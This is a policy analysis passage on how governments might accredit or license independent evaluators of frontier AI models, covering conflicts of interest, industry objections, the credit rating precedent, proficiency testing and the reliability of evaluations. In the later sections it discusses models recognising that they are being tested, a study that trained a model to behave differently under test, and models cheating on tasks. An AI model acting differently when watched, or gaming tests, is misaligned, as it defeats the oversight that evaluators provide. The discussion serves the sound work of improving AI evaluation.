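The European Commission has powers with no equivalent in CAISI's voluntary agreements. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance if the developer's information is not enough. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

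Experts appointed under Article 92 must know AI, be able to work carefully and objectively, and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A firm that depends on developers' fees could therefore qualify as an external evaluator under the Code but struggle to qualify as a Commission expert. This difference makes sense because the Commission would mostly use its experts when it had reason to doubt what a developer had told it. The appointment covers a particular evaluation and does not give the expert a general credential.

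### Testing models while approving other testers

The most serious objection to using an institute as an accreditor is that it would oversee organisations that do the same work as its own staff. Suppose an institute tests a model and finds no dangerous cyber ability, and a private evaluator then finds one. When the evaluator next applies to renew its accreditation, the institute has to judge the method that exposed its mistake. Even a fair refusal would look like revenge, and an evaluator that expected this might not report its finding.

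ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard that accreditation bodies must meet, bars them from providing the services they accredit. A safety institute that wanted other countries to recognise its accreditations through the usual international arrangements would therefore probably have to stop testing models. It would then gradually lose the experience that made it attractive as an accreditor.

Public institutes don't depend on evaluation fees, so they have less to gain than a commercial evaluator from keeping competitors out. They still compete with private evaluators for staff and for developers' time. Charnock and colleagues note that supporting outside evaluators takes up staff time at AI companies. A developer with only a week for outside testing before a release may accept the government's testers and turn others away, particularly if the same institute decides whose results count.

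An institute could also pass on gaps in its own tests to the evaluators it accredits. Applicants would have good reason to copy those tests, because the institute's assessors would recognise them as sound. If the tests all missed the same ability, several approved evaluators could agree that a dangerous model was harmless.

### When government priorities change

An institute can also lose its independence from the government that funds it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News cited two former officials as saying the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that findings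 might be softened or suppressed to please the technology industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Secrecy would do even more damage to an accreditor, because other testers can often repeat a disputed model test but can't easily tell whether an evaluator failed its assessment because of poor work or because its findings had embarrassed someone. CAISI's official tasks also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An evaluator whose results supported such regulation might reasonably doubt that CAISI would assess it fairly.

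Britain's institute has been more stable, but it has also changed as its ministers have changed. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, well before its move to the Cabinet Office. The government website now lists DSIT's assurance roadmap as published under the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so any scheme built on it would need a new government's support.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will significantly erode neutral technical oversight by federal agencies. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. A separate clearinghouse would avoid the conflict between testing and approving, but it would be no safer from political pressure than CAISSI if the president could dismiss its leaders at will. The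 same concern applies to the Under Secretary proposed in the FRONTIER Act.

### Separating advice from the decision

Accreditation would also take testers away from research. If 20 evaluators applied in a year and each application took two specialists four weeks, an institute would need three to four people working on applications full-time. Britain's institute could probably manage that, but it would strain CAISSI. Fees could pay for more staff, though experienced testers are hard to hire even at high salaries. An institute might recover some of the time later if approved evaluators took over its routine tests.

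An institute would do better to advise on an applicant's technical work and leave the accreditation decision to another body. The United States already does this for laboratories that test voting machines. Under the Help America Vote Act of 2002, NIST examines the laboratories and recommends which ones to accredit, and the Election Assistance Commission votes on them. If the commission accredits a laboratory that NIST has not recommended, it must publish an explanation.

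In Britain, UKAS could decide whether to accredit an evaluator, with advice from the AI Security Institute. The institute should put its advice in writing and let the applicant respond, so that UKAS doesn't have to rely on the institute's word alone. Only people with clearance should see secret details. If the institute had tested the same model as the applicant and reached a different result, UKAS could ask another country's institute to review the applicant's method instead. Advising UKAS would require only a few of the institute's staff for each application, and the institute could keep testing models.

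## The case that licensing is premature or harmful

Some critics of these plans say governments shouldn't approve evaluators yet, because nobody knows enough about evaluating AI to judge who does it well. These critics could accept approval once methods and standards had matured. Others expect approval to do harm even in a mature field, by protecting established firms, giving weak audits official authority or pushing out independent researchers.

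### The software industry's letter

The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026) wrote to Senator McNerney on 25 August, two weeks before SB 813 became law, with a detailed case for waiting. BSA's members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY. BSA welcomed the previous day's amendments, which removed the planned state commission, but still opposed letting California designate IVOs.

BSA objects that California legislators are deciding who is qualified to audit AI before they have decided which uses of AI need outside verification or what an audit should examine. The state also doesn't generally require private companies to have AI audits.

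BSA also warns that designation could favour some methods before the field has matured. This could happen even if no official rejected an alternative, because applicants would copy the methods the agency had already accepted, clients would prefer designated organisations, and evaluators with other methods would lose work. If a state had approved a procedure with the smaller token budget from the British institute's cyber test, evaluators would have had an official reason to stop there and miss what the model could do with more tokens.

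Officials can revise their criteria, and neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act prescribes a single method. SB 813 asks applicants to propose their own methods, and the FRONTIER Act would require officials to revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete. But official approval can be slow. The R Street Institute's *The Certification Bottleneck* (2026) argues that government certification is delaying federal agencies' move to quantum-resistant encryption. An agency could avoid some delay by approving how an evaluator validates and updates its tests, as accreditation bodies do with flexible scopes, instead of approving each test.

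BSA's strongest point is that SB 813 doesn't require applicants to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of comparable work, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. The state could therefore designate organisations of very uneven competence, and customers and courts might trust them all equally.

This is a reason for stricter criteria, which the California agency has until January 2028 to write. But stricter criteria conflict somewhat with BSA's worry about favouring particular methods, because demanding a long track record now would favour existing organisations and methods.

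BSA would prefer to build on international standards. It notes that the joint AI committee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC has published more than 20 of them, and that SB 813 doesn't require California's criteria to conform to any. An evaluator working in several countries might have to meet separate rules in California. But California's criteria for frontier testing would have little to conflict with yet, because Singapore proposed the first international standard for testing generative AI only in April. The law also requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit frameworks as far as practicable.

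BSA's last concern is that voluntary audits will become expected. Under SB 813, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant in a lawsuit over harm, so companies might buy audits to protect themselves. BSA asked legislators to say that the absence of an audit can't by itself establish negligence. That would reduce the pressure to buy audits without affecting who qualifies as an IVO. The leading developers already face this expectation because they promised outside audits in the White House accord. Desai points out that two developers could keep that promise with assessments of very different rigour.

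BSA proposes that companies run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own high-risk systems instead of undergoing outside audits. That may be enough for a company that uses AI to screen loan applicants. Frontier developers already do much of this, but outsiders can't check it.

### Whether audits or auditors should come first

NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet businesses, made the opposite complaint about Illinois's SB 315. It testified in May that the bill would require audits when no recognised standards, certified auditors or "licensing structures" existed. It predicted that the audits would become "theater", and asked legislators to drop them or first study whether the necessary auditors and standards could exist. ATA Action (2025), a telehealth lobby group, had made a similar complaint about a California bill on AI in health care, which required independent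 auditors without defining who could be one.

These complaints are partly arguments for approving auditors, because Illinois passed its law despite them. If no official has approved any auditors by 2028, each developer will decide for itself who is competent.

If legislators accepted both BSA's and NetChoice's objections, they couldn't start by choosing auditors or by requiring audits. They would have to wait for agreed standards. That position is coherent, but the wait could be long, since the international overview of AI testing alone took more than five years.

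NetChoice has a better argument about what auditors would have to judge. It asks whether a 0.1% or 0.01% chance of catastrophe would count as an "unreasonable" risk. Training would not let an auditor answer that, because how much risk to accept is a political choice. In the final Illinois audit, auditors largely avoid the question because they check whether a developer follows its own framework.

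Others agree that order matters but don't oppose approval. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the audits in OpenAI's June policy blueprint depend on prerequisites that the blueprint doesn't state. Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, treat similar gaps in the plans for an industry-funded body as design problems and say they "are not reasons to delay".

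A law could also help create the profession that critics say is missing. An August article in Fortune (2026) predicts that the FRONTIER Act would draw engineers, auditors and eventually insurers into independent verification. But Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, acknowledges that assurance professions in other fields took decades to build and grew out of experience. People can gain that experience only by doing assessments, which is a reason to start with light forms of approval and add stricter ones later.

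The argument that it is too early is least convincing against registration, because a registry can record who does which work and how, even if experts disagree about the best method. BSA itself seemed less worried about AB 1405, California's bill for a registry. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in 2025 BSA sent a letter of concern about costs and the immaturity of the industry, and nobody formally opposed the bill.

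More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Some of them could gain work from these standards, but they also know best how unsettled their methods are. California's governor has asked a group of experts to report by November on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit.

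### Free-market objections

Waiting for better methods wouldn't help if the main danger is that established firms will use approval to keep competitors out. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that used to decide which airlines could fly which routes. In 40 years, the board never approved a new major long-distance airline (a "trunk carrier").

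Licensed evaluators would also benefit from having few rivals, and developers might prefer a small group of evaluators they know well. The leading developers are already trying to shape their own oversight. Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) describes talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test models before release. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) notes that CDT, which is not a free-market group, has also warned of capture and "regulatory moats".

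The airline comparison is imperfect. The Civil Aeronautics Board had to decide whether the public needed another airline, which let existing airlines argue that it didn't. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would judge an applicant's plan and independence without having to decide whether the market had room for another IVO. Still, those tests are loose enough that officials could exclude a newcomer unfairly, and the bill sets no deadline for deciding an application. Congress could reduce the danger by adding a deadline, requiring written reasons for a refusal and allowing an appeal.

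The libertarian Reason Foundation was more sympathetic to California's plan. In *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, it called the 2025 version a possible alternative to heavy-handed regulation because developers could choose whether to seek certification. But it warned against giving private verifiers coercive power, citing a 2024 federal appeals court ruling that FINRA, the brokerage regulator, had exceeded its authority by expelling a firm without adequate government oversight.

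That warning matters most for Hadfield and Clark's design, in which private regulators could impose requirements and collect fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would report and recommend, and government officials would decide on enforcement. California's final law gives IVOs no enforcement powers either.

### False assurance

Approval could also make a poor assessment more convincing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". CDT sees real benefits in outside assessment, and its criticism is of bad design rather than approval itself.

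CDT's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. In *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), a National Academies workshop record, CDT's Alexandra Givens recalls that when advocates asked why the audits didn't cover disability discrimination, they were told it would be too hard to measure. A hiring tool could therefore pass its audit and still reject disabled applicants unfairly.

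Officials who approve frontier evaluators could make the same mistake. They can examine an evaluator's automated question sets much more easily than its judgement about whether a model is hiding an ability. If approval depended mainly on the question sets, an evaluator could qualify without being good at the work that matters most.

The choice of risks creates a similar problem. CDT has pointed out that most industry proposals focus on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. A licensed evaluator might honestly report that a model is unlikely to help with a biological weapon, and a customer might conclude that the model is safe for choosing tenants. Each report should therefore state its scope prominently. California will publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement, but a government could hardly say that about a licence, because licensing an evaluator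 means vouching for it.

Even a good report may have little effect on what a developer does. CDT's Miranda Bogen says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, a developer that rejected an IVO's advice could usually still release its model and truthfully tell the public that a licensed evaluator had assessed it.

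Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the evaluators' own independence standard, makes captured evaluations look independent. By his account, its check on employment ignores recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also requires evaluators to disclose whether a developer's competitor owns them, but doesn't clearly forbid the competitor from controlling them. The standard can do little about an evaluator's fear of losing access for future evaluations.

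AEF-1 is voluntary, so these gaps exist without any licence. But they would do more damage if a government made compliance with AEF-1 its test of independence, because official approval would make them harder to notice. Legislators can write stricter rules, and California's AB 1405 already covers recent employment and job-seeking during an audit.

### Researchers who find faults uninvited

Some useful testing comes from academics, journalists and users whom no developer has hired. In a talk on testing models after release, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre estimates that AI systems reach about a billion people, and doubts that a developer's own testers speak all of those people's languages fluently. Outsiders can find faults that neither those testers nor a contracted evaluator would think to look for. According to an article from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP,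 about a workshop with Stanford and MIT, these outsiders are independent of the companies and need legal protection.

Licensing could harm unlicensed research even without banning it. Developers might give research access only to licensed evaluators, or dismiss a finding because the person who reported it had no licence. A graduate student who finds a way past a model's safeguards in an afternoon is also unlikely to spend months applying for a licence.

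Such research would remain legal under the FRONTIER Act, whose licence covers only an IVO's assessments, and under California's IVO designation, which is voluntary. California's registry is a greater risk, even though registration is the lightest form of approval, because AB 1405 will forbid unregistered people to conduct a covered AI audit as well as to sell one. An academic who tested a developer's safeguards to see whether the company was complying with SB 53 might be conducting a covered audit, even if nobody had paid for it.

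AB 1405 sets no penalty for breaking the ban, and the state would probably be reluctant to pursue a researcher. But a cautious university lawyer might advise against the project. The California agency could remove the doubt by defining an audit as work done for a client.

Legislators could also protect researchers who test in good faith from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a related proposal for "coordinated flaw disclosures", modelled on how security researchers report software vulnerabilities. The proposal includes a process for adjudicating reports, so researchers without an official credential could have their findings taken seriously on the evidence.

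At the same workshop, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said there was no clear way to tell which third-party evaluators were trustworthy, and in what areas. This protection wouldn't solve that problem. A regulator deciding whether to rely on a confidential assessment can't always check the evidence itself, so approved evaluators are still useful. The government can approve evaluators for such assessments and let everyone else publish without approval.

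### How credit rating agencies gained official status

Supporters of AI audits often compare them to financial audits. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, for example, says AI auditors will act like accounting firms. Critics can point to a less encouraging example from finance.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decided that brokerage firms should use ratings to calculate how much capital to hold against their bonds. The SEC then had to specify whose ratings counted. Otherwise, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, a brokerage could have claimed that almost any rating was "recognized", and the SEC might have struggled to object. So the SEC gave Moody's, S&P and Fitch a new official status, "nationally recognized statistical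 rating organization" (NRSRO).

The SEC had defined NRSROs for one rule, but bank and insurance regulators soon adopted the designation, and the SEC used it again in safety standards for money market funds in the early 1990s (Cato Institute, 2007). Private loan contracts also referred to NRSRO ratings. A rating from any other agency was worth much less to investors, because it didn't help them satisfy these rules.

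The SEC designated only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and by the end of 2000 mergers had reduced the total to the original three. The SEC was still trying to settle the criteria for designation in 2005, when its *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* proposed three, including that the financial markets generally accepted the agency's ratings as credible. A new agency would have found that hard to show, since its ratings had little official use until it was designated. Around the same time, *An Economic Analysis of the SEC's Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* counted five designated agencies and concluded that the standard protected them from competition.

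In September 2006, Congress changed the system with a law that let rating agencies apply to register. The SEC (2007) adopted rules on their records, financial reports and oversight the following June. The law made entry easier but barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

This came too late to prevent the failures that the 2008 financial crisis exposed. The agencies had already given investment-grade ratings to many mortgage-backed securities, which are investments built from home loans, and large numbers of these then lost most of their value. In *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), Smith and Wright trace the origin of the NRSRO category to the SEC's decisions between 1971 and 1975.

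The bad ratings had causes besides official status. The issuers of the securities chose and paid the agencies, and the agencies' models underestimated how many homeowners might default at once. But official status made the errors more harmful, because financial rules encouraged institutions to treat a high rating as proof of safety and there were few competing agencies to disagree.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove their reliance on credit ratings from regulations. It also created an SEC office to examine every NRSRO each year, and let the SEC suspend a rating agency's registration for a single class of securities. More rating agencies have registered since 2007, but the original three still dominate the market.

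The history of credit rating agencies is a strong argument against naming a few evaluators and then writing their findings into other laws, but a weaker one against approval with published criteria and regular inspection, which the SEC didn't have in 1975. The FRONTIER Act and SB 813 both provide for published criteria and for removing an IVO, though SB 813 doesn't require regular inspections. An IVO's opinion would also have less official force than a rating once had, since no wide set of rules requires banks, insurers or other institutions to rely on it.

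In other ways, frontier evaluators would be harder to supervise than rating agencies. The rating agencies had thousands of clients, while a frontier evaluator may have only a handful and be more reluctant to offend one. Anyone can check ratings by counting how many highly rated bonds default, yet investors still trusted the mortgage ratings for years. A frontier evaluator might assess a few models a year for dangers that have never occurred, so its mistakes could stay hidden for much longer. An approving body would have to test evaluators' skills directly, because it couldn't wait for their track records to show which ones were bad.

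## Can an evaluator's competence be tested yet?

An approving body that can't wait for a track record needs other evidence of an evaluator's competence. It could check five things, though each can be misleading.

| What the body checks | What this shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff qualifications and experience | Whether the team knows the subject | Whether the team gets enough time, model access and computing power |
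| Written procedures | Whether the evaluator works consistently and keeps records | Whether the procedures lead to correct results |
| Past reports | How the evaluator handled real assignments and described their limits | Dangerous abilities that it overlooked and nobody has found since |
| Validated methods | Whether a particular test measures what it should | Whether the staff can run it well on a new model |
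| Agreement with other evaluators on the same model | Whether the evaluator gets similar results to its peers | Mistakes that they all make |

Definitions of a good evaluator tend to rely on staff and procedures because these are the easiest to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for a leading AI research conference, counts an auditor as qualified if it has expertise in the field, independence, and an established process for protecting sensitive information. An evaluator could meet all three conditions and still get wrong results.

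An evaluator's past reports help show its competence only if they include the details of each test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, argues that a claim about a model's abilities that doesn't explain how they were elicited "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". An approving body could ask for the settings and transcripts behind a few old reports, then rerun one of the tests.

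Validation can catch faulty software. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a public collection whose maintainers run each new version of a test on frontier models and investigate if the score differs from the reference by more than 5%. Such differences are fairly common because authors often don't publish their exact settings. But a test can match its reference score and still be a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the model.

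### Giving evaluators the same model

The most direct way to check an evaluator's results is to compare them with other evaluators' results. Laboratories call this proficiency testing. An organiser gives them all the same item and judges their results against criteria it set in advance. The *proficiency testing* entry in the IUPAC Gold Book, the standard dictionary of chemical terms, notes that this doesn't replace a laboratory's own quality control. For AI evaluators, the item would be a model, perhaps with a set of tasks.

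Suppose an evaluator tries a model on 50 hacking tasks, chosen at random from a larger pool, and the model succeeds on 60% of them. A different 50 tasks would probably have given a slightly different result. The 95% margin for this kind of luck is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.136, or 13.6 percentage points.

The organiser has its own reference result, 70% on another 200 tasks from the pool, with a margin of about 6.4 points. It can compare the two with a proficiency score called En, which is the difference between the results divided by the square root of the sum of their squared margins:

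En = (evaluator's result − reference result) / √(evaluator's margin² + reference margin²)

The evaluator passes if En lies between −1 and 1. Calibration laboratories often use this score to compare their measurements, according to Eurachem's leaflet *Understanding PT performance assessment*.

| Evaluator's result | Reference result | Size of En | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on 50 tasks | 70% on 200 tasks | 0.67 | Pass |
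| 60% on 50 tasks | 80% on 200 tasks | 1.36 | Fail |
| 60% on 500 tasks | 70% on 200 tasks | 1.30 | Fail |

The last row shows a weakness of the En score. This evaluator ran ten times as many tasks as the one in the first row and got the same result, but it fails because its smaller margin of error makes a ten-point difference harder to attribute to chance. Judging evaluators by En alone would reward them for running small tests, so an approving body should also set a minimum number of tasks.

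En accounts only for sampling error, the chance variation that comes from which tasks the evaluator used. It doesn't allow for a small token budget, faulty software, bad grading or a model that recognises the test. A fail suggests that one of these problems caused the difference between the two results, but it doesn't show which result is wrong. If the reference were 60% on 200 tasks and an evaluator with better elicitation got 80% on 50, En would be about 1.5 and the better evaluator would fail. When a score is unusually high, the organiser should check whether the model cheated and, if it didn't, correct the reference.

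The reference value is the hardest part to get right. Eurachem explains that an organiser can fix it beforehand or calculate it from the participants' results. Calculating it from the results would hide any mistake that all the participants made, but a value fixed beforehand may be too low, because nobody knows the upper limit of a frontier model's abilities. In 2024, the AI Security Institute said it was an open scientific question how far evaluations can bring out a model's full abilities, and that the institute itself had a long way to go.

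One way round this is to test evaluators on a model whose hidden behaviour is already known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and co-authors trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. An approving body could commission a similar model and see which evaluators found the difference. Behaviour that researchers plant may be easier to find than behaviour that develops in ordinary training, so passing would be weaker evidence of competence than failing would be of incompetence.

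### How much elicitation changes a score

Differences in elicitation can easily turn a pass into a fail. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute tested six models on five benchmarks with much larger token budgets than evaluators normally use. The models made ten attempts at each task, and in half of them the software told the model whether its answers were right.

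| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
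| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Still, two evaluators who each ran 200 tasks and differed only in their budgets could plausibly get 60% and 72%, which gives an En of 1.3. In separate hacking tests, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. An approving body would therefore have to fix the budget for a proficiency test, or ask each evaluator to report how the score rose with the budget, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend.

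Another source of differences is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and runs it as an agent. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tried three scaffolds with five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as web research, with three attempts at each question. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart on the harder questions when Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault, and 14 points apart when those attempts counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points. The results contradicted Starace's prediction, made before collecting the data, that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. One scaffold had a different set of tools, which may explain part of the gap.

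Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports differences of a similar size on a coding benchmark, where changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch also found that some companies hosting openly available models cut answers short or returned errors, which lowered the scores. Anthropic has noticed success rates changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its systems. A developer can avoid this by reserving hardware for tests, but an outside evaluator usually can't. The organiser of a proficiency test should give every evaluator the same hosting, because otherwise an evaluator might fail due to its host's mistakes.

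Scaffolds don't always matter this much. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) covers six frontier models and more than 62,000 observations on safety benchmarks. As Starace summarises it, the choice of scaffold had little effect on those scores when the question format stayed the same. Starace also cites a comparison of 33 scaffolds in which absolute scores were hard to predict but the ranking of models was stable. An evaluator might therefore be able to tell reliably which of two models is the better hacker, but not whether either has crossed a fixed danger threshold. An approving body should test evaluators on the kind of conclusion they will have to give.

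### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators can also agree with each other and all be wrong if the model behaves differently during tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can spot a test by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asking which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

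Those results show that models can recognise tests when asked to, but not that recognising a test changes their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Knecht and co-authors, who found little change in the behaviour of reasoning models that said they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the evaluator measured.

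Measuring awareness also takes skill. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in models' answers about real conversations depended on which model had taken part in the conversation, enough to change how the models ranked. The questions that worked best for one model could do little better than chance with another. An evaluator that asked every model the same question might wrongly conclude that a model couldn't recognise its tests.

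At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. That was probably the right decision, but a proficiency test that compared only scores would count it as a missing answer. An approving body should include in its test at least one case where the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion, and see which evaluators notice.

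### How closely evaluators agree

On simple question sets, different organisations often get similar results. Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own runs and found that most were close. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a stricter comparison, in which researchers reran three models on 14 benchmarks and checked the score for each question against the official records. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched. Some mismatches on other benchmarks arose because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows.

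Agreement is harder to reach when evaluators test agents. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran its first joint exercise in November 2024 and concluded that small differences in method could have a large effect on results. Its second exercise, in February 2025, compared AI graders with human ones and examined whether the language of a test changes its results.

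Bodies from eight countries and the European Commission took part in the third exercise, the most informative so far (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). One part tested whether two AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two other AI models graded the agents, and people checked the grades. One AI grader disagreed with the human verdict on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the people. For instance, they sometimes passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question.

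The human graders sometimes disagreed with each other too. Some saw harm in a transcript where others saw none, and they had to discuss questions such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) have since studied such cases further in a joint evaluation of accidental leaks. If institutes with shared instructions disagree about what counts as a failure, an approving body can't treat one grader's verdict as the correct answer. It would need to settle the unclear cases before the test or leave them out.

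In the cybersecurity part, institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU varied the settings for two openly available models on 119 hacking tasks. Most changes made little difference, including raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million. This finding seems to conflict with McFadyen and colleagues' results, but the models were different, and one of them used up its budget without making progress. More tokens help only a model that can use them, so a single minimum budget would waste tokens on some models and be too low for others.

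Even with fixed settings, repeated attempts often gave different outcomes. On one of the two hacking benchmarks, one model had mixed results on 57% of the tasks, solving each in some of its ten attempts but not in others. The other model had mixed results on 49%. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. An evaluator that tried each task once could report a success that the next attempt wouldn't repeat.

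None of these exercises was a real proficiency test. In the third, the institutes shared tasks and instructions and divided up the work, so the results can't show how closely they would agree if each chose its own methods. An approving body needs a measure of that agreement to decide how large a difference between evaluators is acceptable.

The institutes agree on some principles. UK AISI lists eight in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026). For example, evaluators should set clear objectives, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report uncertainty. An approving body could turn these into a checklist now. But the network left open which elicitation methods evaluators should prioritise, and in July it was still planning to agree on practices for testing agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice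 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### How fast a test can age

A good test can also stop being useful within months. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that frontier models scored under 1% on its new reasoning test, although people could solve every environment in it. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's verified results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

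If a body had approved an evaluator in March to run this test on the standard setup, by November the evaluator could have followed its procedure perfectly and still reported a score about 30 points below what the model could do. On the adapted setup, the test could no longer distinguish this model from a stronger one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators of frontier models to watch for tests that have become "saturated" in this way.

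Tests of dangerous abilities, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure, are also becoming outdated. McFadyen and colleagues note that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of the British institute's simulated network attacks. They also found that newer models usually benefited more from large token budgets than older ones. A test with a fixed token budget can therefore miss more of each new model's ability, even while its tasks remain difficult.

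### Approving a method or the way it changes

An approving body that accepts one fixed method knows exactly what the evaluator will do, can repeat the test itself, and can compare this year's models with last year's. But once the test is out of date, the evaluator has to choose between the approved method and a better one. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its licence for keeping the outdated method.

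The alternative is a flexible scope, which covers the evaluator's process for updating its tests. The body would examine how the evaluator notices that a test is too easy, how it validates a replacement and who approves the change. Brundage and colleagues favour something similar for audits, where auditors follow a standard process but choose their own methods. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model.

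This gives the evaluator more room to make mistakes, and a dishonest one could drop the tasks on which a client's model had done alarmingly well. The network's guidance offers some protection, since evaluators who follow it record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Under the guidance, scoring should also stay the same across models, but prompts and settings may need to vary to get each model's best performance.

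The body could divide its approval along those lines. It would fix the scoring rules and record keeping, and let the evaluator improve its elicitation without asking first. When the evaluator replaced a set of tasks, it would have to run the old and new sets on the same model. If the model scored 90% on the old tasks and 40% on the new ones, readers would know that a lower score in the next report didn't mean the models had become safer. After a major change, the body could run another proficiency test on a model the evaluator hadn't seen, because a process that looks sensible on paper can still produce a bad test.

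Competence would be much harder to test in experts who probe a model by hand. The AI Security Institute said in its 2024 account that these experts usually try each scenario only once, so there is no second result to compare. The approving body could ask two teams to probe the same model separately and see what each one missed, but that could take several weeks of experts' time, which is scarce. Without such comparisons, the body would have to judge these evaluators mainly by their staff and past reports, and it should state this in the approval.

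## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator must be willing to report a dangerous ability as well as able to find it. Suppose a developer pays an approved evaluator $1 million a year, and the evaluator concludes that the developer's safeguards are too weak. The developer can't cancel the evaluator's approval, but it can hire a different approved evaluator next year. The evaluator knows this, so it may soften its report. Approval helps a little, because a dishonest evaluator could lose it. But it also lets a developer shop for leniency among evaluators that all have an official credential.

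### What each remedy would change

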